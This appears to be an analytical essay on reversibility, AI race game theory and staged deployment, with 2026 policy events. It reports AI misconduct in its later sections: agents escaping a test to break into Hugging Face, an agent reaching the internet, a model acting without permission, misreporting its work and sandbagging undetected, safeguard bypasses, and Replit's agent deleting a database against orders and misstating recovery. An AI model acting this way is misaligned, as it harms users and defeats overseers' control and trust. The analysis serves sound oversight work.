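Entrenched technologies can be removed, though it is difficult. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and whole industries came to depend on it. Governments got rid of it country by country, until Algeria ended the last sales for cars in 2021. That took about a century and harmed a great many children, roughly as one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma. Governments were able to do it because leaded petrol never took away their power to ban it. Gradual disempowerment would be worse than an ordinary case of the dilemma, because AI would become entrenched in the institutions that people would use to control it.

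Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake in such a decision is quick and inexpensive to discover, does little damage while it lasts, and costs little to fix. He also wanted societies to keep a wide range of alternatives open. But spare alternatives take money to maintain, and a uniform system is often more efficient.

### When permanence is the aim

People want some commitments to last. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Such a clause removes one choice to protect later ones, because voters who abolished elections could not vote to bring them back. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as elections or moral reflection. But someone has to decide which sources to accept,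 and a mistake would be hard to correct.

Safety measures raise the same problem. To enforce a permanent worldwide ban on dangerous AI, an authority would have to find secret projects anywhere and overpower any state that protected one. Those powers are close to what a lasting dictatorship would need, and a world authority would have no outside rival. It might start modestly, but *AGI and Lock-in* notes that once a society has set up central enforcement, making the arrangement last far longer could take few additional resources.

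A single government project to build AI safely could improve security and end a race between companies, but it would also give a few officials exclusive access to the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

An expiry date is an obvious but imperfect safeguard. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in October 1981, and its parliament kept renewing it until 2012. Renewal works better as a check if the people voting on it do not owe their positions to the authority. Giving inspection and enforcement to separate bodies would also help, as would limiting the authority to a narrow area, such as large computing centres.

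The two dangers still conflict. A ban that lapses too early could lead to extinction, which no later vote can reverse. If it lasts too long, people lose the benefits of AI but can still repeal it, provided they have kept the power to do so. A strict ban under a government that voters can replace is therefore easier to justify than a milder one under an authority that nobody can remove.

### Signs that the way back is closing

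No single event marks the loss of control on the gradual route, so people have to measure how easily they could still turn back.

Skills are the easiest thing to test. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigned groups, so something else may have contributed. Any organisation can run a similar check by recording how many of its staff can do a sample of the work unaided, and how well. Without such a check, a loss of skill may go unnoticed until the skill is needed, as when American weapons engineers found that they had lost the process for making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

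A fallback system can be judged by when the main system was last fully switched off and what share of its normal work the organisation managed during that time. A backup that nobody has tried for three years can't be relied on.

Changing supplier depends on both legal rights and practical ability. The contract should state whether the customer can leave at short notice and take its data. The organisation should also know how many days the move would take and how many alternatives it has tried on real work in the past year, counting suppliers that resell the same model as one. Businesses that relied on Claude Mythos 5 suddenly had to answer these questions in June 2026.

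Measures of control over computing power should count people as well as companies. Capacity split equally among four firms is much less dispersed than it looks if one minister can give orders to all four. A useful measure is the smallest number of people who could together command more than half of a country's AI capacity. For military systems, the threshold should be far lower than half, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup.

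Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including labour's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much of the law has become too complex for people to follow unaided. These are closer to what matters but harder to interpret. Labour's share, for example, has risen and fallen for many reasons unrelated to AI.

All these measures can decline so slowly that each year's figure seems normal. It helps to agree in advance on a level that will trigger a response, while the people who would have to act still can.

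### Pricing steps that each look reversible

Quasi-option value is easiest to apply to a single irreversible decision, but gradual entrenchment may never involve one. The same reasoning still works if the benefits of each step have to outweigh the harm of making other options harder to choose later.

In the running example, being able to withdraw a deployed system at no cost is worth 6. Suppose six departments adopt the system one after another, and each adoption adds 5 to the cost of withdrawing it. There is a one in five chance that the system is harmful, so each adoption lowers the expected value of being able to withdraw it by 1. After five adoptions, withdrawing a harmful system would still be worthwhile, because it would cost 25 and save 30. After the sixth, it would cost 30, as much as it saved, so being able to withdraw the system would be worth 0.

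None of the six departments made an irreversible decision. If each gained 0.5 from adopting the system and ignored the loss of 1, which fell mostly on other people, the six adoptions together produced a gain of 3 and a loss of 6. A seventh department could truthfully say that its adoption did no further damage, because there was no reversibility left to lose. The remedy is to charge each of the six a shadow tax of 1, under which a department that would gain 2 should still adopt the system.

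In other cases the loss comes all at once. Suppose six hospitals have staff who can work without the system, and any one of them could retrain the others. The first five can lose those skills without harming the country, but if the sixth loses them too, the country suffers the full loss of 6 units. If nobody knows how many such hospitals the country needs, and every number from one to six is equally likely, each hospital's loss of skills has an expected harm of 1 unit when judged from the start. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore a reason to count expected harm from the early steps too.

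The penalty for irreversibility should rise with the length of the commitment. If the system would run for ten periods instead of two, losing the ability to withdraw it after the first period would lower the expected value by 54 instead of 6. Extending this calculation to a lock-in of a million years would produce a number so large that even a tiny probability of lock-in would determine every decision, including whether to create a world authority that might itself become entrenched. A horizon of a few decades is more useful, and is enough to justify paying for spare staff, regular drills and a second supplier.

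Someone has to track the total cost of withdrawing an AI system everywhere it is used, since no department will see that total. A board or regulator could ask for an estimate once a year. It should compare each estimate with the cost when the system was introduced, because the increase since the previous year will nearly always look small.

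## What changes when rivals will deploy anyway

A board can charge its own departments for closing off choices, but not its competitors. A developer that waits may therefore lose the chance to decide because someone else deploys first. Economists use "preemption" to mean moving early to stop a rival from moving first.

In the worked example, waiting one period to learn the truth is worth 8, and deploying irreversibly at once is worth 4. Suppose a rival deploys the same system by the end of the first period with probability ρ. Counting everyone's gains and losses, waiting remains better unless ρ exceeds two thirds, as with the publication of hazardous knowledge. But a developer that counts all the damage and only the benefits of its own system gains nothing if the rival deploys first, and faces an expected loss of 8 in the second period. For that developer, waiting is worth 8 − 16ρ, which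 exceeds 4 only if ρ is below 25%. If ρ is between 25% and two thirds, the developer will deploy at once although people as a whole would be better off if it waited.

### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this to an extreme. The paper first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S that Tan expects to be close to zero. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

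Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following if the leader's payoff is larger. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. That leaves

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

D is absent from this condition because waiting gives no protection against the catastrophe. Leading is profitable in itself, however, only if

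V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

and this threshold rises with D. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, each player would rather deploy than follow, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

Suppose the system costs 8, has an 80% chance of being safe, and gives the follower no benefit. Each player then prefers to lead once the system is worth more than 10. If each would lose 40 in a catastrophe, deploying is profitable only when the system is worth more than 20. At a value of 15, the leader expects to lose 4 and the follower 8, so each player still prefers to lead. If each would lose 80 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 16. Leading is still better by 4, but players now deploy at a loss when the system is worth between 10 and 30, instead of between 10 and 20.

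Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so greater damage from a war only strengthens the case for holding back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

The race gets worse if each player thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Letting the rival lead now seems more dangerous, so if a catastrophe means a loss of 40, the player prefers to lead once its system is worth 5 instead of 10. If the loss is 80, it would race to deploy even a system with no economic value. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who cannot all be right that their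 own company is the safest.

### Where the cancellation fails

The algebra compares only leading with following. If neither player deployed, each would get zero, which is better than the leader's expected loss of 4. Tan excludes this possibility by assuming that the race is under way and the rival will deploy if it can. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the benefit of moving first.

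A good deal depends on how certain the rival's deployment is. Suppose the rival will deploy with probability ρ if the player waits, and otherwise neither ever will. If the follower gets nothing, deploying first is better only if

πV > I + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D

A larger shared loss deters the player from deploying first, unless the rival is certain to deploy (ρ = 1). If deployment has a value of 15 and the catastrophe is a loss of 40, the player should deploy first only if the rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If the loss is 80, that threshold rises to 75%.

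The cancellation also requires the leader and the follower to lose equally in a catastrophe. If the leader would lose 60 and the follower 40, the value at which leading becomes attractive rises from 10 to 15. Unequal losses are likely for harms short of extinction. For example, if one company's system shut down a power grid, that company would face the lawsuits. Tan's assumption of equal losses fits extinction much better.

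Tan's model also gives the leader the prize only if the system is safe, so the probability of a catastrophe still matters even though its size does not. If the chance of a safe system fell from 80% to 40%, a player would prefer to lead only if the prize were above 20, rather than 10. Convincing racers that a disaster is likely could therefore slow them down, even though convincing them that it would be terrible could not. This effect disappears if the leader would keep the prize after a disaster, as a company might keep its market lead after a severe cyberattack. It remains if the disaster would kill the leader, who could then no longer benefit from the prize.

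Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this prediction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused training of Astra for just over two weeks and then released the model to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The pause was short, but an accident can clearly affect a racing company. This may be partly because an accident changes people's estimates of both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

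### When one player's restraint lowers the risk

Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 20. They split it if they move at the same pace, and otherwise the faster one takes it all. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The table compares two assumptions about the risk of catastrophe, which is zero if both hold back. Under the first, the risk is 40% whether one laboratory races or both do. Under the second, each laboratory that races adds 20 percentage points.

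| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff if any race carries a 40% risk | Own payoff if each racer adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Race | Hold back | −20 | 0 |
| Hold back | Race | −40 | −20 |
| Race | Race | −30 | −30 |

If one laboratory racing is enough to create the full risk, a laboratory should race if its rival races, as in Tan's model, but hold back if it trusts its rival to hold back. If each laboratory that races adds to the risk, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

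In the right-hand column, the better choice again depends on the size of the loss. Racing wins a laboratory an extra 10 of the prize but adds a fifth of the loss, so it is better only if the loss from a catastrophe is below 50. At a loss of 40, the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, each expects to lose 6, although both would have gained 10 by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing see the situation this way because they overestimate the gains from winning and underestimate the dangers of haste. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

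*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each add a third of the danger. When they race, they follow the full-speed scenario of Gan's earlier paper, which lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as the industry would require under the rule. This is because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and because delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize.

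If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If the laboratories still competed but each took into account all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall only to 33%. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the assumed 18 months. In the model, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than the same limit on all three, because the other two slow down only partly.

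### More rivals, less safety

Tan's players can become safer only by waiting. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the total goes to speed, which raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they still race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. This resembles Tan's suicide region, except that here the structure of the industry causes it.

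Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. A regulator that capped every firm's computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

Gan assumes that each new laboratory brings its own computing power, and also finds that more competitors mean more risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Mergers would reduce the danger in both models, but they would also leave fewer laboratories in control of the strongest systems, which would make it easier for someone to seize lasting control.

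### Restoring the option to wait

A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out, so the leader again avoids a loss by waiting. In the example with a catastrophe of 40, a planner who counted both players' losses would not deploy until the system was worth 30. Tan shows that a liability of twice D, here 80, would make the leader wait that long. He concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, so liability is better suited to disasters that people survive. Even a liability of 20 would raise the leader's threshold for deploying from 10 to 15.

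Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But in his formula they lose it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If they were certain to lose it for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 16 would deter them as much as the 80 in his formula, so the idea is more practical than he suggests. It would still need competent certifiers and an authority that both players obey, and no such authority exists for Washington and Beijing.

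Sharing the prize reduces how much a firm loses by finishing second. In the same example, guaranteeing the follower a third of the value would also raise the threshold to 30. Developers could share the prize through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models rivalry with a number e, for enmity, and a firm that loses to a safe winner still gets 1 − e of the prize. If two equally matched firms lowered e from 1 to 0.5, each could expect three quarters of the prize instead of half, provided no disaster happened, so each would have more to lose from a disaster, whichever firm caused it.

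The follower's share can also be too large. At an equal split, the follower gets as much as the leader without the burden of going first, so neither wants to deploy first even when the system is safe. Tan welcomes some excess caution because he regards the losses from delay as recoverable, but the deaths of patients who needed the system are permanent. Sharing also depends on the winner keeping its promise, and a winner with overwhelming power might refuse.

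Verified agreements make a rival's deployment less likely and easier to predict. If inspectors can show that a rival is far from ready, a player can keep testing without fear that the rival will deploy first. Tan warns that the same information could trigger a rush to deploy if a lagging player learns that the other is about to do so. He would therefore combine inspection with prize sharing.

A developer with a lead can wait without anyone's agreement until a rival catches up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. The lead therefore depends partly on what the leader releases. If American laboratories held back finished models for six more months, Chinese ones would lose roughly six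 months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, which would let America use some of its lead for safety. Anthropic agrees that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but stresses that Chinese models are not far behind in intelligence. Both can be true, so a developer planning to use its lead for safety should measure that lead in months until a rival could deploy rather than in chips.

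### The dispute over pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

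In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws pressed the companies to act themselves and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company, companies in democracies would next agree on safety standards and speed limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who do not slow development but could verify a later agreement.

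The Indian Express reported that Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei too. But David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, saw no need for a coordinated slowdown, arguing that nothing prevented companies from slowing down on their own. That is a fair challenge to a company with a comfortable lead, though in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, compared the plan to a cartel.

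The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning. These critics have identified a real conflict of interest. A limit that applied only to the most powerful models would burden newcomers less.

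President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Trump's refusal fitted earlier American policy. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on military AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if all laboratories had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would race faster and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

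### Testing the claim that "they would do it anyway"

When a developer argues that rivals will deploy anyway, anyone judging the deployment should ask which rivals, how soon, and on what evidence. "China" is too vague an answer. The developer should name an organisation that will have a comparable system, the computing power to run it at a similar scale, and a reason to deploy it. An American laboratory's nearest competitor may well be another American laboratory, in which case one law could bind both.

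The rival's timing matters only relative to what the developer could learn by waiting. If a safety test takes two months and the rival is six months behind, the rival's progress is no reason to skip it. The developer should also say how much its release would speed the rival up, since ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that about half of Chinese laboratories' present position comes from following American ones.

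A developer's claim that rivals will deploy anyway is weak evidence because it serves the developer's interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces companies' use of the Chinese threat to argue against regulation back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind. Better evidence would include independent tests of the rival's models, its access to chips, and how it responded when others held back. Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators the same day, which suggests that rivals sometimes follow a good example, though this promise required much less sacrifice than a delay would. Estimates of a lead will be rough. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

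The judge then needs to estimate how likely a rival is to deploy, and to decide whose gains count. In the running example, a 50% chance is high enough for a developer that counts only its own benefits to rush, but too low to justify rushing for everyone's sake. Holding back may be better even when a rival is certain to race. If each racer adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100, a laboratory still loses less by holding back.

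## Staging a deployment so that it can be undone

In a staged deployment, a company widens access in steps and can halt or withdraw each step before taking the next. This limits how much it commits at once. Most of the work comes before launch, because a way to withdraw access is much easier to build in from the start than to add later.

### List what each stage makes permanent

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The stages gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. But because OpenAI published the weights each time, it could hold back larger versions but not withdraw those it had already released.

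A company can spot this problem by asking, for each stage, what would remain if it stopped the next day.

| Stage | What may remain after the company stops |
|---|---|
| Training and internal tests | Stolen copies of the weights; damage by agents that reach outside systems |
| Use by the company's own staff | Code and decisions that the model contributed to |
| Selected outside testers | What the testers learned, built or passed on |
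| Hosted access for the public | Harm already done; models trained on the answers; customers who can't manage without the system |
| Published weights | The model itself |

The top row is the easiest to forget, because the model is not supposed to interact with the outside world at that stage. The break-in at Hugging Face began at that stage. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test, compromised outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could stop the model, and Altman told reporters that it had been permanently deactivated, according to notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Hugging Face could change its passwords and rebuild its servers, but nobody could undo the intrusion or make any files the agents had read private again.

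*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. If the model read patients' details, switching it off did not restore their privacy.

A company that learns of a harm from the victim probably has an incomplete list. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

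### Widen access in steps that the company can withdraw

Releasing a model in small steps limits how many people a mistake can hurt. A company can stage both who may use the model and what it will do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later model that the company released in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

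OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in September. It reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It planned to offer them next to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days", Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

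A few days of use, like a short pilot, reveal little about slow harms or attackers who wait. A deployment is staged only if the company sees the results of each step before setting the date of the next.

A company also needs to be able to withdraw access from one group without cutting off everyone else. Anthropic could not do this on 12 June 2026, when the American order against foreign users led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, three days after launch. Before launch, a company can test for this weakness by trying to cut off a single country, customer or feature.

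Success in a small deployment can also create false confidence about a larger one. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that tests of single AI agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, because group size can change the outcome. If the next stage would let thousands of agents interact, the company should first test a group of similar size in isolation.

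### Fix in advance what counts as evidence

A company under pressure to launch will explain away a bad result, so it should decide beforehand which results would stop the launch. OpenAI lacked such a rule in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Automated tests and a small trial with users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead on 25 April. The new version praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and has since called the launch the wrong decision.

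In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a launch because of a bad result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI shelved the October release even though, according to Digital Trends, the model had become better at completing difficult tasks. Giving up a release it wanted is better evidence that OpenAI's halt condition works than a written policy would be.

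Outsiders still cannot see exactly what the standard was. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. After a halt, a company should therefore use new tests to decide whether to resume.

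A new model can look safer than an older one on one test and less safe on another. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Astra never did. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra's awareness of the simulation may have affected the result.

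Astra therefore looks safer than Sol in one test and more dangerous in the other. If a company can choose which test matters after seeing the results, it will usually find one that its model passes. The company should list the tests in advance, require the model to pass all of them before the next stage, and halt the deployment after a single serious failure.

Passing an evaluation may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. It also reports that monitors have more trouble with Astra's written reasoning than with Sol's. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning also needs other evidence, such as independent logs of what the model did.

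Companies and governments also need to agree on how to judge the seriousness of a failure. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones. It has since proposed scoring such bypasses by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. Anthropic has an interest in calling this bypass minor, but if the two sides had agreed on a scale beforehand, both could have used it to check how serious the bypass was.

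A condition fixed in advance is worth little if the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning has some force, because a pause by one company may achieve little while others race. But anyone who had counted on the pledge as a halt condition lost it when competition made it most relevant. A threshold that changes after the company has seen a result, or shortly before it expects one, is a warning sign.

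### Name who can halt

Somebody on duty must be able to stop the system without first getting approval in a meeting. On 20 September 2026, during a training run, an OpenAI agent that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If an agent did harm at a steady rate throughout such an episode, stopping it within 15 minutes of the alert would prevent about four fifths of the harm.

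Continuing by mistake can do far more harm than halting by mistake, which usually wastes a few hours of work. Many people should therefore be able to order a halt, but only a few should be able to order a restart. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, so the restart depended on specific improvements rather than the passing of time.

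A policy can grant staff the power to halt a deployment without making that power usable in practice. A person whose bonus depends on the launch may hesitate to use it, and junior staff may fear the consequences of a false alarm. Managers can check for these problems by counting how many alerts staff overrode and measuring how long each request to stop took to be answered. They can also phone at three in the morning and ask who is in charge.

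### When a government orders the halt

Governments are acquiring their own powers to withdraw models. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments there to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Although the article uses the word "request", the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

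The EU's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and officials sent their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall can end hosted access in Europe, but it cannot retrieve weights that have already been published.

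In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create an emergency power of this kind. Under the version described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

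The bill makes the precaution reversible too. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The main weakness is the word "imminent", since an official who waits until a danger is imminent may act too late if it develops slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

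The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It applies only to systems that earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year, so thezvi objects that every new model would start out uncovered, although "Day one is the most dangerous day." It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether it would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face that prompted the bill. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

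A company should prepare for these orders as it prepares for its own. It needs to know which customers an order would affect, what they would use instead, and how quickly the company could comply.

### Keep the previous system working

People will hesitate to withdraw a system if they have nothing to go back to. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the earlier version. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers lost its extra abilities but could still use older models. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told developers using the model through its service that other Anthropic models still worked, and that Vercel did not know if or when Fable 5 would return. Access resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

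Anthropic also uses an older model as a fallback during normal operation. If its filters block a request to Fable 5, the company sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This lets Anthropic set the filters more strictly, because a user whose request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is that it does not want to rule out any options irreversibly. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through a full retirement under these commitments, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

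The commitment to store model weights is cheap and sensible, but weights alone are not a working service. Bringing a model back for millions of users takes chips, compatible software and engineers who know how to run it, and customers cannot wait weeks for the company to assemble these. The commitment also does not protect customers if the company fails, and each additional stored model could be stolen.

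The older system can become unusable while it is still switched on. A hospital that returns to its old records software might find that the software cannot read anything the new system wrote in the past year. During the early stages, the hospital should keep its data in a form that both systems can read and send a small share of real work through the old one. If errors or delays on that share start to rise, the hospital is losing its ability to switch back.

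### Rehearse withdrawal

An untested withdrawal plan can make things worse. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital ran new software on seven of its eight servers, while the eighth still had old code that began to send unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven, which spread the fault to all eight. The firm lost about $460 million in some 45 minutes. The deployment had seemed reversible because Knight could remove the new software at any time, but nobody had established what would happen if it did.

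In a useful rehearsal, the company withdraws the real system from real users, starting with a small group at a quiet hour. It measures the time from the decision until the last request stops, and then until users are working normally on the fallback. With agents, it must also check for unfinished work, because an agent stopped after taking a customer's payment but before booking the order leaves a problem that someone has to fix.

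Rehearsing a withdrawal annoys customers and takes up staff time, so companies are tempted to make the drills easy. Drills that always succeed, happen at announced times and leave out the largest customers are weak evidence of how a withdrawal would go in an emergency. If withdrawal takes longer at one stage than at the last, the company should not widen access until it has brought that time back down.

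### Approval before an agent acts

Withdrawing an agent does not undo the payments it has made or the emails it has sent. A staged deployment therefore also has to cover the agent's individual actions, with a person approving any that nobody can undo.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a user, Jason Lemkin, although he had forbidden it to make changes. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. An agent could just as easily make the more harmful error of describing a permanent deletion as reversible. The company that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, should therefore decide which actions are irreversible.

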